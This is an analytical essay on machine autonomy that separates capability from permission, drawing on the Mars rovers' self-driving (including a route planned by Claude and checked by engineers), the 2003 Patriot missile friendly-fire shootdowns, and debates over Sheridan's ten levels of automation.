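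High stakes still had an indirect effect. Biesiadecki and colleagues say that because signals were delayed, bandwidth was limited and repairs were impossible, JPL had to design a more conservative vehicle, which needed more time and energy to use its advanced functions. The consequences of failure may therefore have restrained the rovers mainly through their design, years before an operator had to decide whether to trust them.

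Scientific goals also affected how the rovers were driven. Many drives were meant to put the instrument arm within reach of a particular rock, often to within 5 or 10 cm, and a short directed drive was usually enough on firm, level ground. The rovers could also select their own targets of interest, but Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006) report in *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* that this mode "remains largely underused". This may be a better example of under-reliance than the driving, or it may only mean that geologists preferred to choose the targets themselves.

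AutoNav also made some planning harder. Before using the arm, engineers needed a picture, taken from a short distance back, of the ground that would end up under the rover. Under AutoNav they could not predict where the rover would stop, so they could not guarantee that a final short move would be safe. This is a mild form of the problem in the diagram's top right corner. The team made the end of the drive predictable by having the rover turn to a fixed heading and drive a short distance only if its own terrain check found the way clear.

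### Perseverance: better ability

Perseverance landed in February 2021 with a second processor and dedicated hardware for image processing. During its first Mars year, it used AutoNav to evaluate 88 per cent of the 17.7 km it travelled, as Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 km, which Opportunity took 14 years to reach. Curiosity, which landed between the two, completed only about 6.2 per cent of its travels autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

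*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also says that Perseverance has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, but it breaks down the distance up to December 2025 by mode. The rover covered 75 per cent in the standard autonomous mode, which lets it steer around obstacles, and another 23 per cent following the path sent from Earth, whatever its image processing found. The word "evaluate" needs care because the higher figure probably includes stretches where the software mapped the ground but could not change the route. For self-directedness, 75 per cent is the better number, and it is still about fifteen times the twins' share.

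With its new hardware, Perseverance averaged about 93 metres an hour using AutoNav and 82 when following a path from Earth. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people may have handled the short, awkward moves themselves. But AutoNav clearly no longer slows driving as it did on Spirit and Opportunity, where directed driving was three to twelve times as fast.

If mistrust had been the main obstacle, we would expect NASA to have become less cautious before self-driving increased, but in at least one respect it became more cautious. Maimone and colleagues report that NASA was more conservative about software patches on Perseverance than on Curiosity, because Perseverance had to keep working for a planned sample-return mission. Yet Perseverance does most of its own driving. This evidence is inconclusive, because NASA could be cautious about patches without being cautious about driving, but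 it favours the explanation from speed.

The scientists' plans also raised the share. Early in 2022 they wanted to quickly reach an ancient river delta more than 5 km away. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team prioritized AutoNav and kept science stops to a minimum. Autonomous driving suits long stretches with nothing to study, and a rover with the same software would have a lower share if it stopped at every outcrop.

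A later addition, Global Localization, finds the rover's position by comparing pictures from the ground with a map made from orbit. The rover's own estimate of its position becomes less accurate as it drives, which limits how far it can go on one plan. The program runs on a fast commercial processor installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Radiation has damaged that processor's memory, so the software avoids the parts known to be faulty and accepts a position only if two runs agree. In February 2026, after one failed attempt, two runs agreed and the rover adopted the result.

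### Wider permission

Engineers can also give a rover more freedom without making it more capable. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software, AutoNav, could not choose a route that tilted the rover by more than 16 degrees. JPL had based this limit on the worst performance of a test vehicle on pure sand dunes. On the crater floor, the limit allowed nearly all of the rover's driving in the first three years. But for two months in spring 2024, the terrain was so steep or so rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all.

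JPL formed a group to reconsider the settings. After thousands of simulations, the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the clearance required under the rover's belly to 20 cm, as Verma (2026) recounts in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*. The higher tilt limit opened some previously forbidden slopes to the rover without changing its wheels or motors, much as the household's decision opened the baby's bedroom to the vacuum.

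Unlike the bedroom rule, the tilt limit was an estimate of what the rover could do. In hindsight 16 degrees looks like under-reliance, at least on firm slopes. But in 2021 nobody had driven there, and a higher limit might have been over-trust. The same setting can be either one, depending on facts about the ground that the people who choose it don't yet have. Even with the higher limit, the wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent on a sandy slope of around 20 degrees at a place called Midtoya, and the scientists decided to go elsewhere.

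Sometimes the team keeps a function switched off even though the rover already has it. In August 2025 Perseverance began using a new version of its driving software, but JPL had not been able to test everything in it because the rover's full-size twin on Earth could not drive for months after engineers removed wheel motors for endurance tests. The project installed the software on schedule but left the untested new features disabled. This fits Bradshaw and colleagues' account of the early rovers better than the driving of Spirit and Opportunity does, because people held back a function that might work until they had evidence that it did. Staff shortages prolonged the wait. Twenty-five people left the robotic operations team in little more than a year, and budget cuts let it replace only 40 per cent of them.

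So the rover did move up the diagonal, but unevenly. Ability usually came first, and permission followed when somebody had done the tests.

### Planning by software on Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with *waypoints*, the fixed locations at which the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose the waypoints.

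NASA JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers first supplied the model with data and experience from years of driving. The model then joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised them and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. The engineers ran the result through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables and reviewed the route themselves. Ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers adjusted the route there.

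None of this made Perseverance itself more autonomous. AutoNav still steered between the waypoints within any limits the team had set, regardless of who had written the waypoint list. The change was in how work was divided on Earth. Considered as one system, the rover and its planning software could now do more without help, so the system's self-sufficiency rose, but its self-directedness barely did because the model had no authority to send its plan to Mars.

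According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time. They made that forecast after two drives, and the company that published it also makes the model. It is unclear how much of the saved time checking would use up. In October 2026, Verma still described using generative AI to guide AutoNav over longer routes as something the team was exploring.

### The work left for people

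Perseverance set its record for distance driven in a single sol on 19 June 2025, when it covered 411.7 metres, about 98 per cent of them in the standard autonomous mode. The operations team had arranged for it to start as soon as its motors were warm and to continue as late as possible. To do this, they accounted for the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of the cameras, and timed a check of the rover's orientation so that it would not delay the drive. The rover could have driven without this preparation, but probably not as far, so this was a soft dependency in the terms introduced earlier.

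People also have to decide when a safety rule no longer makes sense. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its visual odometry repeatedly failed, which stopped its drives. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the mechanical design that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for that distance without moving it forward, and the ground had proved firm. The software could detect that its measurements were failing, but people had to judge that the failures were harmless there.

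Up to 60 engineers have worked on the rover's robotic operations, which include driving and using its arm and drill. They mark zones the rover must avoid, investigate faults and test software changes. They also decide how much authority to give the rover and are responsible for the results.

Scientists still choose where to go and what to stop for. In August 2026 Perseverance was about 200 metres short of Opportunity's distance record, less than one good day's driving. It had reached ancient rocks that the scientists wanted to study, so it spent the next two months on short drives among them and passed the record on 11 October.

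## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: more freedom than competence

JPL widened Perseverance's permissions after running the tests. The US Army's own tests of its Patriot air-defence system showed from the 1980s on that the software sometimes mistook one kind of flying object for another, but the Army still taught its crews to trust the software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew.

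A battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control van, where two people handle engagements. The software tracks objects in the sky and sorts them into classes, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the software's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

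Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. After the war, the Army was confident in automatic mode, though critics dispute how many Iraqi missiles Patriot hit.

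### The Tornado

The clearest account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend from about 18,000 feet, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

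The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile that killed both men on board the aircraft.

The software classified the aircraft on its own, and the crew decided whether to fire. According to the RAF inquiry, the crew had about one minute, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. With a minute and some training in spotting false alarms, a crew might have held fire, but in ten seconds few people could do more than accept the classification on the screen.

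The two countries also emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the crew, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The RAF inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen couldn't see. It listed seven other contributory factors, including the classification criteria. Programmers had based these on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, which made the criteria much broader than the known Iraqi threat required.

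### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while staying in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. It launched a type of missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to a passing F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

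According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. This version has no phantom missile. The public evidence doesn't settle which version is right.

If Hawley is right, the vacuum cleaner model explains why the standby arrangement failed. Commanders had removed the launcher's capability to fire by putting it on standby, but had left its permission to fire in place. The officer then restored the capability without realising, or remembering, that the permission still stood. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have withdrawn the permission, but it would also have slowed the response, perhaps too much to stop a real missile.

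### Competent against missiles, unreliable among aircraft

Patriot was good at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

Patriot had trouble telling missiles from friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights. US batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were mistakes. If there had been only 90 friendly flights alongside the nine missiles, the same error rate per flight would have produced an average of 0.004 mistaken shootdowns. The calculation is rough, because many flights never came near a battery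 and it leaves out aircraft that the software misclassified but nobody fired at. Still, it shows how the same software can be competent when few friendly aircraft are flying and dangerous when many are. The Defense Science Board similarly called Patriot's largely automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for this war.

The system's freedom is harder to judge. It could always classify an object and prompt the crew to fire, and in automatic mode it could also launch. In the British account of the Tornado shootdown, however, the crew made the final decision, so the system formally had limited self-directedness.

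In practice, the Patriot seems to have had more self-directedness than its rules gave it. The RAF inquiry says crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley argues an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is at the controls. Self-directedness can't be judged from the rules alone. If crews almost never refuse a prompt, the machine is making most of the decisions, and its classifications need to be good enough for that.

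### Over-trust and malfunction

The malfunction on the night of the first shootdown was in the Tornado, whose transponder failed. The Patriot's equipment for encrypted IFF queries was working, and its software applied the criteria its programmers had given it. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but any other aircraft that descended in the same way with a dead transponder would have been in the same danger.

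Over-trust means giving a machine too much freedom, and it can last for years before anyone is hurt. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, when crews were using the automatic mode. Correcting over-trust requires improving the machine beyond its original design, reducing its freedom or keeping it out of situations it can't handle, rather than repairing a broken part.

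The phantom missile in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is closer to a malfunction, because the system reported something that wasn't there. But interference is to be expected in a war with dozens of radars, and the false track led to a launch because the system was in automatic mode.

### How crews came to trust the display

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He worried about what he called a lack of vigilance among operators and wanted to know how to keep them alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

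Hawley's team read the investigators' reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Developers had automated what they could and left operators to catch the errors, without checking whether people could do that job. Tests had revealed the misclassifications, but the warnings didn't reach the training courses. Crews practised set routines and rarely practised judging ambiguous cases. The Army also tended to give these posts to its newest people and move them on quickly.

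*Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) adds that the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews after the 1991 war. One officer told the researchers, in effect, that the Army had been wrong to think automation did not require well-trained crews. This is good evidence for IHMC's second claim, that machines that do more on their own need better coordination with people. To overrule the software, an operator who only supervises it has to know how it reaches its classifications, which someone doing every step by hand may not need to know.

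Hawley was not neutral, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Two of his co-authors on the 2014 article are IHMC researchers, so the article doesn't give IHMC independent support. But the RAF inquiry also faulted the training, and the Defense Science Board noted that operators had learned to trust the software.

### Was the real problem isolation?

Much of the RAF inquiry's report concerns problems other than the machine's freedom, including the crew's poor communications. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link showing the wider air picture, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. They also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that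 all coalition aircraft used, although it is unclear whether the Tornado's faulty set could have answered in that mode.

The Defense Science Board likewise found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It reported that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. On this view, the crews mainly needed better information and more practice in questioning what the display showed.

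Both explanations refer to autonomy but mean different things by it. The RAF inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous operation" as a contributory factor, by which it meant that the crew and their equipment were working apart from headquarters. SpaceNews, reporting the Defense Science Board's findings, wrote that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. A data link would address the first problem, but it would not stop a crew from approving whatever the software proposed. Giving the crew more control would address the second problem.

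Isolation does not fully explain the F/A-18 shootdown. According to Central Command, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and this made things worse because each report of a missile made the others more confident. Two Patriot radars that classify objects in the same way do not independently confirm each other's reports. A link to a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft, would have been more useful, but the Defense Science Board found that the forces could not yet reliably match tracks from different systems.

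The two explanations are largely compatible. IFF codes, data links and trained partners all affect how well a battery can identify an aircraft, so their absence helps explain why its competence was low. The diagnosis of over-trust is that nobody reduced the battery's freedom to match. Commanders could have told a battery without codes or a data link to hold its fire against supposed anti-radiation missiles, at some risk to its own crew. But the diagnosis doesn't settle whether to restrict the battery or equip it better.

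### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Such a rule would probably have saved the Tornado. But a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to seek approval, and Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Air Force had replaced over-trust with under-reliance, and it still held the authority to approve Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

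Commanders could have imposed a narrower restriction by withdrawing only the permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles. The batteries would still have been free to engage ballistic missiles, which they handled well. This would have protected the Tornado but not the F/A-18, which was shot down when a battery fired at a supposed ballistic missile.

Better classification would have helped in both cases. The RAF inquiry wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, and the RAF commander who reviewed its report recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and warning the crew of any failure. The Army developed new Patriot software. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that a later version still misclassified some targets in ground tests, firing at some it should have left alone and failing to fire at others it should have engaged.

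To improve coordination and stop relying on two people in a van, the Army tried out a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still all too frequent in the first big test of the new software and centre. He thought that the test unit had not been properly trained, and DOT&E found that some tasks now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

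Instructors began teaching crews how to question a classification, and a trial course built around difficult cases had good results. But by 2017 training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. DOT&E reported at one point that there was no money to fix the training and that managers had accepted the risk this posed to the next operational test. Patriot hit all five of its targets in that test series, which ended in late 2017, but DOT&E judged the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in three earlier rounds of testing.

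## One machine on a ten-level autonomy scale

The most widely cited scale of automation dates from the 1970s and has ten levels. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes would be levels 5 and 6. The IHMC researchers claim that no single scale can represent autonomy, and this scale is their main target.

### An undersea scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people to control underwater vehicles remotely, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. Divers were then going about as deep as they could, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Remotely controlled vehicles could take over some of the work, but their arms were clumsy and they could sense little in cloudy water. A robot that needed no operator had some appeal, but nobody yet had the devices or the knowledge to build one. Sheridan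 and Verplank instead recommended *supervisory control*, in which a person gives a machine instructions and monitors it while it works by itself for short periods.

In one example from their laboratory, an operator would record a short program for taking a nut off a bolt by moving a mechanical arm and pressing buttons. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the nut did not come off, the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Once the nut came free, the program ended and the operator was back in control.

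To describe the range of possible designs, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a table of ten levels. Its title restricted it to decisions about "a single elemental decisive step". The table ran to three pages, and for each level it had one column for what the person did and another for what the computer did, with arrows between them. Later authors usually reproduced a much shorter list that describes only the computer. Johnson and colleagues print one adapted from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), so Sheridan himself had a hand in the shorter version. In slightly different words, it runs:

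| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the person asks |
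| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts by itself, and ignores the person |

Authors who reproduce the list often mark level 1 as "low" and level 10 as "high".

### The level 6 machine

In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues took the details of level 6 from the original table. They also gave their machine the reporting rule from level 8, so that one example would contain every kind of function. They consider this fair because a footnote in the 1978 table mentioned other possible variations. The resulting machine chooses an action, tells a person in time for them to stop it, and later reports what it did only if asked.

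Suppose the machine is an arm on an underwater vehicle, and it has to grip a damaged pipe. The work is then divided like this:

| The operator | The arm's computer |
|---|---|
| Asks for possible grips | Finds them |
| Asks it to choose one | Chooses a grip |
| Approves the choice | Closes the gripper |
| Asks what happened (optional) | Reports |

The arm could count as fully autonomous in terms of self-sufficiency, because its computer does all of the task work by finding the grips, choosing one and carrying it out. In terms of self-directedness it would have no autonomy, according to Johnson and colleagues, because it does nothing until somebody asks or approves. Its score of six out of ten makes it sound semi-autonomous and doesn't show this difference.

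Both extreme verdicts are slightly overstated. The list of functions shows which steps the computer carries out, but not how well. An arm that crushed every pipe would have the same functions and the same score. The machine is fully self-sufficient only if it is also good at finding and choosing grips, which the 2011 article seems to assume.

How self-directed the arm is at level 6 depends on whether the person has to approve its action or can only veto it. In the written description, the person can stop the action, so the gripper closes if nobody answers. The accompanying diagram instead requires approval, as at level 5, which would leave the gripper open. Johnson and colleagues point out that the diagram omits a "stop" function. With a veto, the arm has only a little self-directedness, because somebody still has to ask it to find and choose a grip. The gap between what it can do and what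 it is allowed to do is then narrower than Johnson and colleagues say, but the number six still doesn't show that gap.

The two soda robots are further apart on the scale. The capable one waits for approval before each movement, which puts it at level 5. The one that can't open refrigerators belongs at level 10 because nobody controls it, even though it fails to bring its owner a soda.

The levels mostly describe who decides. Ability is a factor mainly at the lower levels, because a computer has to be able to find options before it can offer them. The list is more coherent as a rough scale of self-directedness than its critics allow, but it can't also measure how much a machine can do. Rewording the levels would not help, because no single scale can measure both if they vary separately, as they did in the rovers and the Patriot batteries.

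### Single steps and whole missions

Other objections concern how people have used the scale since 1978. The nut program shows why restricting the scale to a single step mattered. Each time the arm pulls, its computer decides whether the nut is free without input from a person. That decision is at level 7 or above, depending on what the computer reports. But a person worked out how to remove the nut and specified every movement, so the decision about method is at level 1. Both ratings are correct, but each applies to one decision rather than to the machine as a whole.

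Researchers nevertheless extended the levels from single steps to whole machines, and to teams of people and machines. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that the published descriptions had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues, who quote him, count the loss of context among the problems with levels as usually formulated. This problem comes mainly from misuse, and their own two dimensions would have the same problem if someone rated a whole vehicle as "high" in self-sufficiency without naming the task.

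In the report that introduced the ten levels, Sheridan and Verplank forecast that "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish" (quoted by Johnson and colleagues). They did not expect machines to move up the scale until nobody had to interact with them, though some people also treat level 10 as the end point.

### Reporting, filtering and choosing

The list itself also has faults. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports after it has acted. A machine that moves from level 7 to level 9 gains no new abilities and no new permission to act on the world. In policy terms, somebody has waived its obligation to report. Its score rises by two even though the people around it now know less about what it is doing, which is the problem in the top right corner of IHMC's diagram.

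Johnson and colleagues say the scale mixes task work with teamwork. Finding options, choosing one and starting the action are task work, while asking, approving and reporting are ways for two parties to coordinate. In the original table, only the person could ask for something and only the computer could report. The scale therefore has no obvious level for the robot in Fong's thesis, which asked people whether the shapes ahead of it were rocks.

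The order of the levels is doubtful too. At level 3 the computer narrows the options and the person chooses, so the person seems to hold the power. Johnson and colleagues ask whether this is still true if the person has no other way of finding out what the options were. Suppose there are 40 ways to grip the pipe, and the computer shows the operator three. If each halving of the options counts as one step, going from 40 to one takes about 5.3 steps. The computer does 3.7 of them and the operator does 1.6. If all three grips are bad, choosing among them is of little use.

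This arithmetic treats every discarded option alike, though most of the other 37 grips may have been hopeless. An operator who can call up the full list also has more power than one who can't. So whoever filters the options doesn't always have more power than whoever selects from them, but we can't tell from the level alone who has more. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the final decision, but their display had already identified the aircraft as a missile.

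Parts of the list are in a sensible order. From level 2 to level 4, the person sees fewer options at each level. From level 5 to level 6, an unanswered prompt changes from preventing an action to allowing it. Joining these short sequences into one scale causes the trouble. The underwater arm has level 6's veto and level 8's reporting rule, so someone who cared mainly about reporting could just as well rate it level 8.

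Experiments give a further reason to treat the functions separately. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied people working with a computer on a control task. When the person and the computer generated options jointly, an arrangement halfway between manual and automatic, they did significantly worse than when either did it alone. Automating the choice among options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but it improved performance only slightly. A designer therefore can't assume that performance rises or falls steadily with the level, though this doesn't prove that the levels are in the wrong order.

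### Several functions at once

The diagram of the level 6 machine shows each step following the one before. It leaves out that a person who is supposed to stop an action in time has to watch while the computer works. Johnson and colleagues see this omission as a sign of a wider habit of treating simultaneous work as a sequence. Adding functions for watching and stopping would fix the example, but would not help with a machine that does several jobs at once, each with its own division of labour between person and computer.

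Airlines ran into this difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had at first defined strict levels of cockpit automation. But pilots can engage the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director and the flight management system in various combinations. If each of the four could be on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations, while a scale that adds one feature at a time has only five levels. After some experience, the airlines dropped the strict definitions and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

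An airline could still give each cockpit feature its own level, so the cockpit example is a good argument against assigning one level to the whole cockpit but a weaker argument against using levels at all.

### What designers need to know

Suppose the designer of the underwater arm wants it to choose a grip without waiting for a request. The change might raise the arm's level. Johnson and colleagues argue that the designer cannot use levels to judge whether it would be an improvement, so the designer can only build both versions and compare them.

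They propose instead to write down, for each step, what each party needs from the other. To choose a grip, the computer may need the operator's preferences and any constraints on the work. To approve the choice, the operator needs the computer's reasons and some indication of its confidence. The list shows some drawbacks of the proposed change before it is made. If the arm chooses without being asked, the operator no longer sees the options first and has one less opportunity to direct the work.

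This is better guidance than a number, but it doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If a current is dragging the vehicle away from the pipe, saving a few seconds may matter more than seeing the options. The designer would still have to build and test the design, but would have a clearer idea of what to measure.

### The Pentagon's advisers

By 2012 the US Department of Defense had paid for many studies of levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board had earlier examined Patriot's record, and one of its task forces reviewed these studies for *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force concluded that the levels were not particularly helpful in design and were even counterproductive, and recommended that the department stop debating their definitions.

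The task force objected to levels mainly because they direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. A mission involves many functions that change as it goes on, often several at a time, and each may need a different division of labour. According to passages that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the task force also thought the Pentagon had wasted time and money reconciling definitions of autonomy, and that efforts to turn 1970s ideas into plans for developing new machines had been unproductive.

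Much of this criticism is about misuse of Sheridan's levels, and the task force itself wrote that people often misinterpret them. For example, a higher level is not necessarily harder to build than a lower one, though some people read the scale that way. A machine at level 10 may be far easier to build than one at level 5, because a program that ignores its operator doesn't need a way to explain itself.

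The board saw no value in the scale that others were using to measure progress, but it complained that the military was underusing autonomous functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, and automatic return to base when a vehicle loses contact. In IHMC's terms, the board was complaining about under-reliance.

The task force proposed replacing levels with a three-part framework for examining a design: who makes which decisions at each echelon of command, how this changes over the course of a mission, and what the design gives up in return for what it gains. The Pentagon adopted the framework, at least in its presentations. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) was still recommending it to the defence industry three years later.

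Bradshaw and colleagues report that the task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics was unanimous about the levels. Its members had considerable experience, but their view was still a judgement, and nobody had compared machines designed with levels to machines designed without them.

### Evidence for degrees of automation

Defenders of levels can cite experiments, and they had moved beyond the single list well before the board's report. In 2000 Parasuraman and two colleagues divided the work that a computer can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a medical system might diagnose a patient entirely by itself but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman and his colleagues also wrote that automation changes what people do and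 doesn't merely replace it, which is one of IHMC's main points.

The four stages partly address the complaint about mixing unlike functions. Johnson and colleagues reply that the stages show how the functions differ but still leave out how they depend on one another.

The stages also let researchers combine results from very different kinds of machines. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one design as more automated than another if it had a higher level within a stage, automated a later stage, or both. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by their results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1.

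More automation generally went with better performance when everything worked, with an average agreement of 0.51. When the automation failed and people had to take over, the pattern reversed, with an average of −0.34. People with more automation also tended to be less aware of the situation. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. Harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond helping people analyse information to selecting actions for them.

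If this result holds generally, it answers the objection that levels offer designers no guidance. It suggests that designers can automate analysis fairly freely but should be more careful about automating the choice of action. The evidence is not uniform, though. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, one of the 18, people had better awareness when the computer chose the action.

The method can't rank a machine that automates an early stage heavily against one that automates a later stage lightly, for the same reason that nobody could rank a vacuum that cleans three rooms against one that cleans a single room and climbs stairs. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison. They therefore support only a partial ordering, which may not help a designer choose between two very different machines.

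### Students and professionals

The most direct confrontation came in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. It opened with a paper by David Kaber, who had co-written four of the 18 experiments. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he noted complaints that some levels should never be used, and that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question.

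Kaber admitted that the experiments often disagreed, but he wanted to keep the levels because he found them handy, saw nothing ready to replace them and hoped that more detailed models would predict better. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of both the four stages and the meta-analysis, was more confident. He argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. The IHMC group instead recommended analysing interdependence to decide what to automate.

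Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, were the most sceptical. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used participants other than students, and that one of these four had used military personnel working outside their own expertise. More automation improved routine performance in the experiment with airline pilots, worsened it in the one with military personnel, and made no significant difference in the other two. Of the four, only the experiment with air-traffic controllers measured how well people did the main task after a failure, and it found no significant difference.

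They also cited their own, then unpublished, experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The operators' awareness of the situation rose as more of the procedures were automated, which is the opposite of the lumberjack effect.

All this is a good reason not to treat the trade-off as a law in cockpits and control rooms. It doesn't prove that the trade-off is absent there, since a comparison can fail to reach significance just because it had few participants, and pilots and controllers are harder to recruit than students. More data would help, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone will collect enough. They cite a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines presupposed large amounts of performance data that did not exist and probably never would. They argue that if seven decades of work have produced such poor predictions, the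 concepts might be at fault.

Practitioners have also been critical of the levels. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect who had spent several meetings reviewing them with colleagues asked whether anyone in the audience found them useful, and nobody said yes.

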